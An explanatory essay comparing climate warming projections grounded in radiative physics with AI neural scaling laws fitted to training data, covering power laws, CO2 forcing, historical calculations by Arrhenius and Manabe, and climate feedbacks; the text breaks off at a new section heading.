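# Global warming projections derived from physics and AI scaling laws fitted to data

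## Forecasts from physical law and forecasts from fitted curves

A projection of global warming is an estimate of how far Earth's average surface temperature will rise if the heat-trapping gases in the atmosphere follow a given path. Climate scientists make these projections by solving equations for radiation, air and water. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide (CO2) by hand in 1896, and Syukuro Manabe moved the calculation to a computer in the 1960s. A neural scaling law is a formula that relates an AI model's error to its size, the amount of its training data and the computing used to train it. Developers find the formula by training many smaller models and fitting a curve to the results, then use it to estimate how good a large model will be before they pay to train it. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted such curves in 2020, as did Jordan Hoffmann and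 colleagues at DeepMind in 2022, in the study that produced the Chinchilla model.

Both kinds of forecast are conditional. A warming projection takes emissions as given and a scaling law takes the size of the training run as given, so neither predicts how much coal people will burn or how many chips a company will buy. This matters when checking an old forecast. In *Chapter 1* of the latest full assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, Chen, Rojas and colleagues (2021) judge past temperature projections broadly consistent with later observations. The match improves once they allow for differences between the assumed and actual changes in Earth's energy balance.

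### Calculating a result and fitting a curve

An electric kettle delivers 2,000 watts to a litre of water at 20 °C. Warming a litre of water by one degree takes about 4,200 joules, so warming it by 80 degrees to boiling takes 336,000 joules, which the kettle supplies in about 168 seconds. This is a forecast from first principles, meaning that it follows from established laws and is not fitted to observations of the result, such as timings of kettles. Such a forecast can use measured inputs, like the 4,200 joules, as long as they come from other experiments and nobody has adjusted them to produce the right answer.

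Suppose a parent marks a child's height on a doorframe at every birthday. The marks run from 102 centimetres at age four to 138 at age ten, and a straight line through them rises by 6 centimetres a year. The line is a fitted curve, which means that someone chose its form and set its numbers so that it passes close to past observations. It gives a height of 144 centimetres at age eleven, which is probably about right, and 258 centimetres at age thirty. Both are extrapolations, predictions for conditions outside the range of the data, and no one could tell from the marks alone that the first is sound and the second absurd.

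The mechanism, the causal process that produces a regularity and determines when it holds and when it fails, rules out the second reading. Children grow at plates of cartilage near the ends of their bones, and these plates harden after puberty. Anyone who knows this will distrust the line beyond the mid-teens, though no one can calculate a child's height from the laws of physics. So a person can know a mechanism without being able to calculate its result. For the kettle, we know the mechanism and can also calculate the result. The same physics that gives the 168 seconds also shows that the calculation stops applying at 100 °C, when the energy goes into making steam and the water stops getting hotter.

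Climate scientists often defend their projections on the ground that physical laws stay the same even as the climate changes. *What is a climate model?*, from the ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes, makes this point when it contrasts climate models with statistical extrapolation from present-day conditions. An AI scaling law has no comparable physical laws behind it. Using one to forecast is closer to predicting a child's height by extending a line through the marks on a doorframe, although the data are far better.

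### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A large language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts little by little. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) puts modern systems at hundreds of billions of parameters and trillions of training tokens. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the whole training run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It grows roughly in proportion to parameters times training tokens, so doubling both roughly quadruples it.

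Loss is the average error of the model's predictions. For a language model, researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and average this over a long text. A token given a probability of one half contributes 0.69, one given a tenth contributes 2.30, and one predicted with certainty contributes zero. No model can bring the average to zero, because text is not fully predictable. For example, both "tea" and "coffee" can follow "she poured herself a cup of". Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, write the lowest possible average as the entropy of the next token given the tokens before it, which depends only on the text. The corresponding term in a fitted scaling law is the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of scale removes. This term is estimated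 from the fit and may differ from the true entropy. The rest of the loss is called the reducible loss.

Loss also doesn't directly measure what an AI model can do, which is what most people want to know. Many abilities improve as loss falls, but *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) lists some tasks on which larger models do worse and others on which performance drops before it recovers. It concludes that predicting performance on particular tasks remains a challenge. An accurate forecast of loss can therefore still leave it unclear what a model will be able to do.

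### Power laws, and why they look straight

Most scaling laws are power laws: the reducible loss is proportional to the input raised to a fixed negative power. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep learning theory, gives the basic form as

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

where C may be compute, data or model size, L∞ is the irreducible loss, A is the coefficient and α is the exponent. With an exponent of 0.1, a tenfold increase in C multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79, a cut of 21 percent. The next tenfold increase cuts 21 percent of what remains. A hundredfold increase leaves 63 percent of the original, and halving it takes a factor of 1,024. With an exponent of 0.5, one tenfold increase would already leave only 32 percent.

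The irreducible loss makes the gains look even smaller. In a hypothetical example with an irreducible loss of 1.7 and a reducible loss of 1.0, using ten times the compute lowers the total loss from 2.70 to 2.49, a drop of less than 8 percent.

Subtracting the floor and taking logarithms of both sides turns the formula into

log(L − L∞) = log A − α · log C

which is the equation of a straight line. On logarithmic axes equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Each tenfold step to the right lowers the curve by the same distance, which the exponent fixes. The coefficient sets how high the line starts. Only the reducible loss gives a straight line, though. The total loss bends as it nears the floor, and the bend may be too slight to notice in the range where anyone has data.

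That last point can seriously distort an extrapolation. Suppose the invented formula is correct and a researcher has runs at 1, 10 and 100 units of compute, with losses of 2.70, 2.49 and 2.33. A different power law, with no floor and an exponent of about 0.032, matches the first and last losses and misses the middle one by 0.6 percent. With a little noise in the measurements, the two formulas are hard to tell apart. At a million units, the true loss is 1.95, but the formula without a floor predicts 1.74.

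Real fits have shown a milder version of this problem. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found in *Skaling* that the standard formula misjudges the loss when a model has very little or very much data for its size. Their alternative lets model size and data interact, and it cut the average percentage error by a factor of 1.5 to 3, both within and beyond the fitted range. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, raise the further possibility that the functional form of scaling laws may be an artefact of overly constrained fits. A theory that determined the form of the curve would remove this doubt, though others could remain.

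### The equations that both fields have

AI researchers, like climate scientists, know the small-scale equations of the systems they study, so they have more than data to work with.

Physics-based climate projections use the laws of radiation, Newton's laws of motion for air and water, and the conservation of energy and mass. A climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into cells and applies the equations for these laws to each cell, one time step after another. The Encyclopedia of the Environment's *Climate models* gives a typical cell width of about a hundred kilometres and a time step of a few tens of minutes.

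For a neural network, the equation is the update rule of gradient descent:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η · ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ stands for all the parameters and t counts the training steps. The gradient ∇L gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The rule moves every parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate η scales that distance. In practice, each step uses a small batch of the data and a refined version of the rule, which the programmers also wrote.

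Simon and Kunin base their case on the observation that "nothing about the learning process is hidden." Researchers have the architecture, the data, the objective and the update rule, and they can record every parameter at every step. Climatologists have no comparable access to the atmosphere. The paper identifies complexity as the obstacle. Billions of parameters interact nonlinearly, their paths depend on settings such as the learning rate, and no one has found a simple way to characterise the structure of the training data.

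The two fields differ in how much of the large-scale quantity, warming or loss, researchers can calculate from the small-scale equations. Physicists can use the laws of radiation and laboratory measurements of how CO2 absorbs infrared light to calculate how much less heat escapes to space when the CO2 concentration doubles, which takes them a good part of the way to calculating the warming. Researchers have no comparable way to calculate a large language model's loss from the update rule used to train it. They can get the loss by applying the rule step by step, but that is the training run itself and takes just as much compute. Simon and colleagues write that "we still do not know" why loss falls as a power law or what sets the exponent.

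Simon and colleagues nonetheless expect a theory, by analogy with the physics of gases. Physicists derive the gas law without following every molecule, by taking the limit of infinitely many particles, and the result describes real gases well. Many theorists hope that a large network is likewise a rough approximation of an infinitely large one that mathematicians can solve, though Simon and colleagues concede that no one has yet made this idea precise or proved it. They also compare scaling laws to the laws of Kepler and Boyle, which were first observed as regularities in data and explained later.

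Comparing scaling laws to physical laws makes them seem somewhat more reliable than they are. Lavie and colleagues note that physical laws have centuries of precise experiments behind them, whereas the exponents of scaling laws can change with the way a network learns or how researchers prepare the data. *Quick paper review*, a critical review on the forum LessWrong, raises a different objection. It argues that the theory has mostly explained facts experimenters already knew, and has produced few practical results apart from rules for carrying training settings over from small models to large ones. This second objection matters more for forecasting, because a theory that only explains results after they are measured cannot improve predictions.

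### Fitted parts of climate models, derived parts of scaling

Climate models combine physical law with some fitting to data. A typical cumulus cloud is less than a kilometre across, far smaller than a model's grid cell, so the model cannot simulate it directly from the equations of fluid motion. Modellers instead use a parametrisation, a simplified formula for the average effect of such clouds on the cell. These formulas usually rest partly on physics, but they contain numbers that modellers must supply, and the IPCC (2007) acknowledged in its Fourth Assessment Report that some of those numbers cannot be measured even in principle. Modellers therefore commonly adjust them until the simulation matches chosen observations or its heat budget for the planet improves, a practice known as tuning. The same report concluded that if a model has been tuned to an observation, its agreement with that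 observation is not evidence in its favour.

This limits the argument from unchanging laws. Newton's laws will hold in a warmer world, but a cloud formula that modellers adjusted to match today's clouds might not. To the extent that a climate projection depends on such formulas, it too extrapolates from a fitted curve.

Some researchers have begun to calculate parts of scaling laws rather than fit them. Cagnetta and colleagues derive the exponent for the case where data is the limiting factor from two statistics of the text: how quickly the correlation between tokens weakens with distance, and how quickly additional context stops improving prediction. Their formula has no free parameters, and it matched the curves they measured when they trained small models on children's stories and Wikipedia articles. This comes close to a prediction from first principles, but they estimated the second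 statistic from the losses of trained networks, because counting it directly from text is computationally infeasible. The input is therefore not wholly separate from the kind of result the formula predicts.

*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes the rival hypothesis that the exponents are fixed and that changes in data or architecture alter only the coefficients. This is hard to reconcile with a formula whose exponent depends on the statistics of the text. The disagreement is representative of the field. In October 2026, Enoch and Dohmatob still described first-principles explanations as limited even in simple settings, in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*.

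The two fields differ greatly in how much their forecasts rest on a known mechanism, but it is not obvious how this affects the quality of the forecasts. Astronomers used Kepler's laws to predict planetary positions well for decades before Newton explained those laws, and a well-understood mechanism can give a very wide range of answers if one number in it is poorly known. The case for relying on mechanism is strongest when a forecast reaches far beyond the data or conditions have changed. Does knowing the mechanism make forecasts of warming more reliable than forecasts of loss, and if so, how far beyond the data must a forecast reach before the difference is visible?

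## How radiative physics turns added CO2 into warming

The step from added CO2 to reduced heat loss depends more directly on physical law than any other step in a warming projection. A few lines of arithmetic show that doubling the CO2 in the air would warm Earth's surface by about 1.2 K if nothing but temperature changed in response. (A change of 1 kelvin, or K, equals a change of 1 °C.) The IPCC's best estimate of the full warming is 3 K. The difference comes from feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour in warmer air, which are harder to calculate.

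### Earth's energy balance

A planet can lose heat to space only by radiating it. If it absorbs more energy from sunlight than it radiates, it warms. Warmer bodies radiate more, so the warming continues until the two flows match. Physicists can therefore find a planet's temperature by setting the sunlight it absorbs equal to the heat it emits.

At Earth's distance, sunlight carries about 1,361 watts per square metre. Earth intercepts a disc of this light but has the surface area of a sphere, which is four times as large, so the average is about 340 watts per square metre. Clouds, ice and other bright surfaces reflect roughly 30 percent, which leaves about 240. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the heat that a perfect emitter radiates as σT⁴, where T is its temperature and σ is a constant of nature, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ in these units. So

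σT⁴ = 240, which gives T = (240 / 5.67 × 10⁻⁸)^(1/4) ≈ 255 K

Earth emits about 240 watts per square metre to space, as much as a surface at 255 K (−18 °C) would. The actual surface averages about 288 K and emits about 390 watts per square metre. Water vapour, CO2 and other greenhouse gases absorb most of this and emit radiation of their own, both upward and downward, so most of the radiation that reaches space comes from the atmosphere. Air temperature falls by about 6.5 K per kilometre of height, so air at 255 K lies about 5 kilometres up, and Earth radiates to space as though from that height.

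Like the kettle calculation, this one works from first principles, but it takes Earth's reflectivity as given. If warming changes the clouds, the 240 watts per square meter of sunlight that Earth absorbs also changes, and the calculation can't predict by how much.

### How CO2 changes the level from which heat escapes

A molecule absorbs infrared light if its vibrations move electric charge back and forth at the frequency of the light. Nitrogen and oxygen molecules, which make up most of the air, each consist of two identical atoms, so they absorb almost none. CO2 has a carbon atom in a straight line between two oxygen atoms, and its charges shift when the molecule bends. It bends about 20 trillion times a second (20 terahertz, or THz), which matches infrared light with a wavelength of 15 micrometres. A surface at 288 K emits strongly near this wavelength.

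At wavelengths near 15 micrometres, CO2 absorbs radiation from the ground within a short distance. CO2 higher up also absorbs and emits, and only radiation from a height with little CO2 above it reaches space. Adding CO2 raises that height. In the troposphere, the lowest 10 to 15 kilometres of the atmosphere, higher air is colder and emits less, so Earth begins to lose less heat than it gains. *Fermi Resonance and the Quantum Mechanical Basis of Global Warming* (Wordsworth, Seeley and Shine, 2024) defines the radiative forcing of CO2 as this drop in emission with surface and air temperatures held fixed.

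Most of the forcing from added CO2 comes from the edges of its absorption band, where it absorbs weakly enough that some radiation from the surface and lower air still gets through. At the centre of the band, radiation already escapes from the stratosphere, the layer above the troposphere, where the air no longer gets colder with height. Raising the escape level within that layer does little to reduce the heat loss. An old objection to the greenhouse theory, that more CO2 should make no difference because it already absorbs nearly all the radiation it can, is therefore close to the truth at the centre of the band but not at its edges.

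### Why each doubling adds about the same forcing

The absorption by CO2 weakens roughly exponentially on either side of the band's centre. *A Net Flux-Weighted Analytical Generalization of the Greenhouse Effect* (2026) sets out the classical argument from this fact to a logarithmic rule. Let x be the distance from the centre of the band, C the concentration of CO2, k₀ the strength of absorption at the centre, m the mass of the air column and a the rate at which absorption weakens. Then the optical depth τ, a measure of how opaque the atmosphere is, is

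τ(x) = C · k₀ · m · e^(−a|x|)

Where τ is well above 1, almost no radiation from the surface gets through, and where it is well below 1, almost all of it does. The edge of the opaque region lies where τ equals 1, at

x_edge = (1/a) · ln(C · k₀ · m)

Doubling C moves each edge outward by (ln 2)/a, whatever the starting concentration. For CO2, absorption falls by a factor of e (about 2.72) for every 0.37 THz or so, so a doubling widens the opaque region by about 0.26 THz on each side.

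In these two new strips, space receives radiation from the cold stratosphere in place of radiation from the warm surface. Wordsworth and colleagues use temperatures of 217 K and 288 K for the two, and at these frequencies the colder one emits only about a third as much. The forcing is the width of the strips multiplied by the difference in emission. Each doubling adds strips of the same width, so it adds about the same forcing, and the total grows with the logarithm of the concentration:

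ΔF = 5.35 · ln(C/C₀)

Here C₀ is the starting concentration and ΔF is the forcing in watts per square metre. Doubling the concentration gives a forcing of 5.35 × 0.693, or about 3.7. Going from 560 to 1,120 parts per million produces the same forcing as going from 280 to 560, though it takes twice as much CO2.

Gunnar Myhre and colleagues published the coefficient 5.35 in 1998. As *Modelling Coupled Oscillations of Volcanic CO2 Emissions and Glacial Cycles* (2017) explains, they combined several detailed methods of computing radiation and condensed the results into this simple formula. The formula is therefore also a fitted curve, but they fitted it to calculations based on measured absorption by gases, without using the global temperature record. Wordsworth and colleagues put its accuracy at around 10 percent. The IPCC's 2021 assessment gives a slightly higher figure of about 3.9 watts per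 square metre per doubling, mainly because it defines forcing to include how clouds and air temperatures adjust to the added CO2 before the surface warms.

By the same argument, the rule should have limits. With too little CO2 to make any part of the band opaque, there would be no edge to move, and the forcing would grow in direct proportion to the concentration. At very high concentrations, weaker bands would start to matter, including those near 10 micrometres, which now contribute only around 5 percent of the forcing. Even within the normal range, successive doublings do not produce exactly equal forcing. Added CO2 cools the stratosphere, and *State-dependence of CO2 Forcing and its Implications for Climate Sensitivity* (2022) finds that the forcing depends mostly on the temperature of that layer and grows as it cools.

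### Tracing the logarithm to the molecule

The argument so far relies on the exponential shape of CO2's absorption band, which physicists look up in a database. Wordsworth and colleagues set out to derive that shape from the properties of the molecule.

Besides bending, a CO2 molecule can stretch, with both oxygen atoms moving away from the carbon and back together. The stretching frequency is about 40.1 THz, almost exactly twice the bending frequency of 20.0 THz. Wordsworth and colleagues describe this match as apparently a coincidence. The match lets the two motions exchange energy, much as two pendulums do when they hang from the same string. This effect, called Fermi resonance, pushes two energy levels that would otherwise be close together to about 3 THz apart. Molecules can then absorb in side bands about 1.5 THz above and below the bending frequency, and in a further pair about 3 THz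 away.

The side bands are weaker because a molecule can absorb there only if it is already vibrating. At 288 K, the fraction that sets the strength of the first pair is about 0.036. The second pair needs twice as much vibrational energy, so its fraction is 0.036 squared, or about 0.001. The strength therefore falls by about the same factor with each equal step away from the centre. This roughly exponential decline gives the logarithmic rule, by the argument above.

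Wordsworth and colleagues calculate that absorption falls by a factor of e every 0.40 THz, compared with 0.375 THz from a fit to the full database. They needed only 750 spectral lines, while the database has around 100,000 in the same range. An earlier numerical study by Shine and Perry found that Fermi resonance accounts for about half of the total forcing.

Their estimate of the forcing itself is less accurate, at 5.1 watts per square metre per doubling of CO2, well above the standard 3.7. They attribute the gap to their simplified treatment of the atmosphere, which leaves out clouds and the overlap with other gases, and the close match for the shape of the band supports this explanation. They describe their reasoning as only "mostly first-principles", which is fair, since physicists originally worked out the strength of the resonance from the spectrum of CO2. That spectrum is still a measurement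 of a gas and not of the climate. The derivation explains why the rule is logarithmic, but physicists still rely on detailed computation with measured spectra for the best value of the coefficient.

### The Planck response

After a doubling of CO2, Earth takes in about 3.7 watts per square metre more than it gives off. The surface and the troposphere warm until the balance returns. How much they warm depends on how much extra heat Earth radiates for each kelvin of warming, which climate scientists call the Planck response.

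A first estimate comes from the slope of the Stefan–Boltzmann law, 4σT³. At 255 K this is about 3.8 watts per square metre per kelvin. At the surface temperature of 288 K it is 5.4, which Wordsworth and colleagues treat as an upper limit, because much of Earth's radiation leaves from colder air. Detailed calculations give about 3.2. The main reason that this is lower than 3.8 is that they warm the surface and the troposphere but keep the stratosphere, which supplies some of the radiation, at its old temperature. Dividing the forcing by the Planck response gives

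ΔT = 3.7 / 3.2 ≈ 1.2 K

and the IPCC's forcing of 3.9 gives the same answer after rounding.

The same method works for the CO2 that people have already added. The air held about 280 parts per million before industrialisation and held about 425 in the mid-2020s, so

ΔF = 5.35 · ln(425/280) ≈ 2.2 watts per square metre

ΔT = 2.2 / 3.2 ≈ 0.7 K

The CO2 concentration has risen by 52 percent, but the forcing is already 60 percent of that from a doubling, because forcing grows with the logarithm of concentration. The 0.7 K is not directly comparable to the warming measured today, because the calculation covers only CO2, leaves out feedbacks, and assumes that the surface has finished warming. In fact, other greenhouse gases have added to the warming, particles from burning fuel have offset part of it by reflecting sunlight, and the ocean is still taking up heat.

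### Arrhenius and the heat of the Moon

Arrhenius, in *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air* (1896), wanted to know whether changes in CO2, then called carbonic acid, could have caused the ice ages. He needed to know how strongly CO2 and water vapour absorb the heat that Earth gives off, but he could not afford the apparatus to measure it. He instead used observations of the Moon by the American astronomer Samuel Langley, who had spread the Moon's heat into a spectrum with a rock salt prism and measured it in 21 groups of rays. Rays from a low Moon pass through more air, and therefore more CO2 and water vapour, than rays from a high one. Arrhenius compared readings taken at different Moon heights and humidities to estimate how much each gas absorbed in each group.

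Arrhenius then treated the atmosphere as a single layer and balanced the flows of heat, using the same radiation law that gives 255 K for Earth as a whole. He did this for every ten degrees of latitude and each of the four seasons. Warmer air can hold more water vapour, and he assumed that relative humidity, the amount of vapour in the air as a share of the most it can hold, would stay the same. So after each calculation he raised the water vapour to match the new temperature and calculated again.

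For a doubling of CO2, Arrhenius calculated an average warming of about 5 °C near the equator and 6 °C at 60 to 70 degrees north. He also found the logarithmic rule, though he said it held only within the range he had investigated. Raising CO2 by half gave about 3.4 °C of warming, and raising it by roughly half again added about the same amount. By his figures, a fall in CO2 to 55 to 62 percent of its level in his day would have been enough for an ice age.

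Arrhenius found the direction of the effect and its logarithmic form, but his warming for a doubling of CO2 is nearly twice the IPCC's best estimate of 3 K. Poor absorption data were probably much of the reason. Langley's readings seem to have stopped short of the band at 15 micrometres, which is the most important one for CO2. A longer path through the air contains more of both CO2 and water vapour, so their amounts tended to rise together in the data and their effects were hard to separate. Arrhenius conceded that in part of the spectrum he might have attributed some of water vapour's absorption to CO2. He described his results for a doubling and beyond as extrapolated, and thought that his formula made them somewhat too high. The American Institute of Physics, in its history of climate calculations, says that his theory left out some essential factors and could give no more than a crude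 hint.

### Callendar and the balance at the surface

In 1938 the English engineer Guy Callendar used improved measurements of absorption to estimate that a doubling of CO2 would warm the surface by about 2 °C. He also calculated that CO2 from burning fuel was warming the world by about 0.003 °C a year, and compared this with weather station records, which showed a rise of about 0.005 °C a year over the previous half-century.

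Callendar's estimate of the warming from doubled CO2 is closer to modern estimates than Arrhenius's, but his method had a serious fault. He balanced heat flows at the surface while neglecting convection, in which warm air rises and carries heat upward. Jeevanjee, Held and Ramaswamy (2022) raise this objection in *Manabe's Radiative–Convective Equilibrium*, though they consider his treatment of radiation reasonable.

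The surface and the air above it exchange heat so readily that they warm more or less together. If the surface becomes one degree warmer than the nearby air, the heat flow between them increases by about ten times as much as radiation to space would increase if the surface and the troposphere both warmed by one degree. The balance between incoming sunlight and outgoing infrared at the top of the atmosphere determines their temperature. A calculation that balances heat at the surface and keeps convection constant can be badly wrong. When Fritz Möller added the effect of water vapour to such a calculation in 1963, he found an extreme sensitivity to CO2 that later models did not reproduce.

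### Manabe and Wetherald's column of air

In 1967, Manabe and his colleague Richard Wetherald correctly applied the energy balance to a whole column of air. Their model used a single column to represent the average of the planet. They calculated the heating and cooling at each height from sunlight and from the infrared radiation of water vapour, CO2 and ozone, and updated the temperatures in small time steps until the column gave off as much heat as it took in. Wherever the temperature fell with height by more than 6.5 K per kilometre, they reset it to that rate as a simple substitute for convection. Like Arrhenius, they kept relative humidity fixed.

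Doubling CO2 from 300 to 600 parts per million warmed the model's surface by about 2.3 K with average cloudiness, and by close to 3 K with clear skies. Fixing the amount of water vapour instead of the relative humidity roughly halved the warming, bringing it near the 1.2 K from the Planck response alone. Jeevanjee and colleagues point out that earlier researchers had used convection, realistic radiation or fixed relative humidity, but nobody had combined all three with energy balance at the top of the atmosphere.

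Two of these ingredients did not come from first principles. The lapse rate of 6.5 K per kilometre is an observed average. Fixed relative humidity is an assumption, which Manabe and Wetherald defended by noting that relative humidity changes only modestly between summer and winter. Jeevanjee and colleagues report that the assumption has since held up well in much more detailed models and in observations.

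The clear-sky result is close to today's 3 K partly by luck. The 1967 model left out the extra warming from changes in clouds and from the loss of reflective snow and ice, but errors in its treatment of radiation, which Manabe later corrected, happened to make up for this. A hand calculation by Wordsworth and colleagues is also partly lucky. They divide a forcing of 5.1 watts per square metre by a response of 2.3 watts per square metre per kelvin, which allows for water vapour, and get 2.2 K. They call this reasonably close to the results of much more complicated models, but the standard forcing of 3.7 would give only 1.6 K. Both calculations use a sound mechanism but reach a plausible number with the help of offsetting errors, so matching that number is not a strict test of the physics.

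### Measuring the radiation from the ground

A more direct test is to look for the change in infrared radiation itself. Feldman, Collins and colleagues (2015), in *Observational determination of surface radiative forcing by CO2 from 2000 to 2010*, used sky-facing spectrometers at one site in Oklahoma and one in Alaska. More CO2 should increase the infrared reaching the ground from a clear sky at the wavelengths where CO2 emits. Warmer or moister air has a similar effect, so the researchers used temperature and water vapour measurements to isolate the contribution of CO2.

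That contribution grew by 0.2 watts per square metre over the decade at both sites, with uncertainties of 0.06 and 0.07, and the result agreed with the calculations. It also rose and fell with the seasons as plants took up and released CO2. According to the climate news site Carbon Brief, satellites had earlier recorded the strengthening greenhouse effect, but Feldman and colleagues wrote that there was still little direct observational evidence for the effect of these gases.

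Feldman and colleagues measured the 0.2 watts per square metre at the ground, whereas the logarithmic formula gives the forcing higher in the atmosphere, about 0.3 for the same rise in CO2. Near the ground, water vapour already emits at many of the same wavelengths and masks part of the change. CO2 also accounted for only about a tenth of the total increase in downward infrared. The study confirmed that radiation calculations handle added CO2 correctly at two places under clear skies. This supports the 3.7 watts per square metre indirectly, because physicists obtain that figure with the same kind of calculation.

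### A cooling stratosphere

Manabe and Wetherald's model also predicted that added CO2 would warm the troposphere but cool the stratosphere, with the cooling increasing with height. Ozone warms the stratosphere by absorbing sunlight, and CO2 cools it by emitting infrared to space. With more CO2, the upper stratosphere emits more and settles at a lower temperature. A brighter Sun would tend to warm both layers, so warming below with cooling above helps distinguish the effect of CO2 from that of the Sun. Extrapolating past surface temperatures could not have produced this prediction, because they contain no information about air 40 kilometres up.

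In 1967 there was no long record to check the prediction that the stratosphere would cool. Weather balloons and satellites later showed cooling in the lower stratosphere, and *Exceptional stratospheric contribution to human fingerprints on atmospheric temperature* (Santer, Po-Chedley and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to the layer between 25 and 50 kilometres. Satellite data show that this layer cooled by 1 to 2 °C from 1986 to 2022, with stronger cooling higher up. To test whether natural variation could explain this, the researchers compared the observed trends with simulations from nine climate models in which neither human influences nor external natural ones, such as volcanic eruptions, changed from year to year. The observed cooling trends were more than ten times as large as the typical trends in these simulations. Including the higher layer made the human signal five times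 as strong relative to natural variation.

CO2 caused only part of the cooling. Industrial chemicals destroyed part of the ozone in the late twentieth century, which also cooled the stratosphere, though the layer between 25 and 50 kilometres was less affected than the air below it. The ozone has been recovering slowly since then, but in the simulations the stratosphere keeps cooling through the first half of this century, increasingly because of CO2. On average, the models produce more cooling in the stratosphere and more warming in the troposphere than the satellites recorded. Errors in the satellite data and natural variation in the Pacific may explain some of the difference. The observations are much stronger evidence for the pattern that Manabe and Wetherald predicted than for the amounts of cooling and warming in today's models.

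## Feedbacks, clouds and tuning: the measured part of climate projections

Radiation laws and laboratory spectra give about 1.2 K of warming for doubled CO2 if only temperature responds. The rest of a projection depends on how water vapour, snow, ice and clouds change as the planet warms. Changes that strengthen or weaken the warming are called feedbacks, and they are measured by how many watts per square metre they add to or remove from Earth's heat balance per kelvin of warming. Physicists can calculate the water vapour feedback almost as reliably as the forcing. They can't calculate the cloud feedback as reliably, so they estimate it from satellite records and from models with hand-adjusted formulas.

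### Forcing divided by feedback

Climate sensitivity (in full, equilibrium climate sensitivity) is the eventual global warming from a doubling of CO2. Physicists calculate it in the same way as the 1.2 K, except that they divide the forcing, F, by the net feedback, λ, which combines the Planck response with all the feedbacks:

sensitivity = F / λ

The Planck response alone gives a λ of about 3.2. A feedback that strengthens warming lowers λ and so raises the sensitivity. In *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter of the IPCC's latest assessment, Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021) put F at 3.93 watts per square metre and estimated each feedback separately. In the table, positive values strengthen warming, and the ranges are the IPCC's "very likely" ranges, meaning a probability of at least 90 percent. The last column divides the forcing by the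 running total of the feedbacks.

| Response to warming | Central value (W/m² per K) | Very likely range | Sensitivity so far (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planck response | −3.22 | −3.4 to −3.0 | 1.2 |
| Water vapour and lapse rate | +1.30 | 1.1 to 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Snow and ice | +0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 | 2.5 |
| Clouds | +0.42 | −0.10 to 0.94 | 3.4 |
| Vegetation and atmospheric chemistry | −0.01 | −0.27 to 0.25 | 3.4 |

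The total is −1.16, which gives a sensitivity of 3.4 K. The IPCC's best estimate is 3 K because it also uses other evidence, including the warming measured so far and the climates of the distant past.

### Water vapour, snow and ice

Thermodynamics determines how much water vapour air can hold. The Clausius–Clapeyron equation gives the fractional increase in this limit per kelvin of warming as L/(R·T²), where L is the heat that evaporates a kilogram of water (2.5 million joules), R is the gas constant for water vapour (461 joules per kilogram per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At 288 K this comes to 6.5 percent. The figure is higher in the colder air aloft, and climate scientists usually quote about 7 percent. If relative humidity stays the same, the amount of vapour in the air increases by the same percentage.

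Forster and colleagues give a feedback of 1.36 for this increase at constant relative humidity, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Changes in relative humidity add nothing on average, give or take 0.06. The table's figure is slightly lower because it includes changes in the lapse rate, the rate at which temperature falls with height. In the tropics, the upper troposphere warms more than the surface because rising moist air releases heat as its vapour condenses. The warmer air aloft then radiates more heat to space. Models with more of this upper warming also have more vapour there, so the two effects partly cancel, and scientists know their sum more precisely than either effect alone.

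Satellite data give a water vapour feedback of 1.85, with a standard deviation of 0.32, and climate models give 1.77. Both figures are higher than 1.36 because they include the extra moistening of the upper troposphere but not its cooling effect, which is counted in the lapse rate feedback.

Snow and sea ice are bright, and when they melt they expose darker land and water that absorb more sunlight. This feedback certainly amplifies warming, but its size has to be measured. Satellite studies disagree even on the contribution of Arctic sea ice, with two estimates of 0.31 and another of 0.16. Much of the gap comes from differences in how researchers account for clouds, which reflect some of the sunlight before it reaches the ice.

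### Clouds and the formulas that stand in for them

Clouds cool Earth by reflecting sunlight and warm it by absorbing infrared from below and emitting less from their cold tops. Warming can change their height, area and brightness at the same time, and these changes determine whether clouds cool the planet more or less. Forster and colleagues therefore assessed the main cloud types separately.

High clouds rise as the troposphere deepens, and their greenhouse effect grows with height, which strengthens warming. Low clouds over the cool subtropical oceans cover less area and reflect less sunlight, which also strengthens warming. They were the largest source of uncertainty about cloud feedbacks until researchers combined satellite observations with simulations fine enough to compute the clouds explicitly. The largest remaining uncertainty concerns the anvil-shaped clouds that spread from the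 tops of tropical storms. These may shrink with warming and let more heat escape, but models don't yet capture this well.

The IPCC puts the chance that clouds weaken warming overall at less than 10 percent. A direct estimate from satellite data for 2000 to 2010 gave a cloud feedback of 0.54, close to the 0.42 in the table. Its standard deviation was 0.7, so the agreement is weak evidence for the table's value.

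Climate models disagree about clouds mainly because of parametrisations, the simplified formulas that replace processes too small for the grid. A cell 100 kilometres wide can have an average relative humidity of 90 percent and still contain patches of saturated air where cloud forms. One widely used formula sets the cloudy share of the cell at

cloud fraction = 1 − √((1 − h) / (1 − h₀))

where h is the cell's relative humidity and h₀ is a threshold below which the formula gives no cloud. With h at 0.90 and a threshold of 0.80, clouds cover 29 percent of the cell. With a threshold of 0.75 they cover 37 percent. No one can look this threshold up in a table of physical constants, because it stands for all the unevenness of the air inside the cell. Further formulas set how quickly droplets turn into rain and how much dry air mixes into a rising cloud. Two teams can make different but defensible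 choices and get clouds that look much alike today but respond differently to warming.

### How a modest error grows

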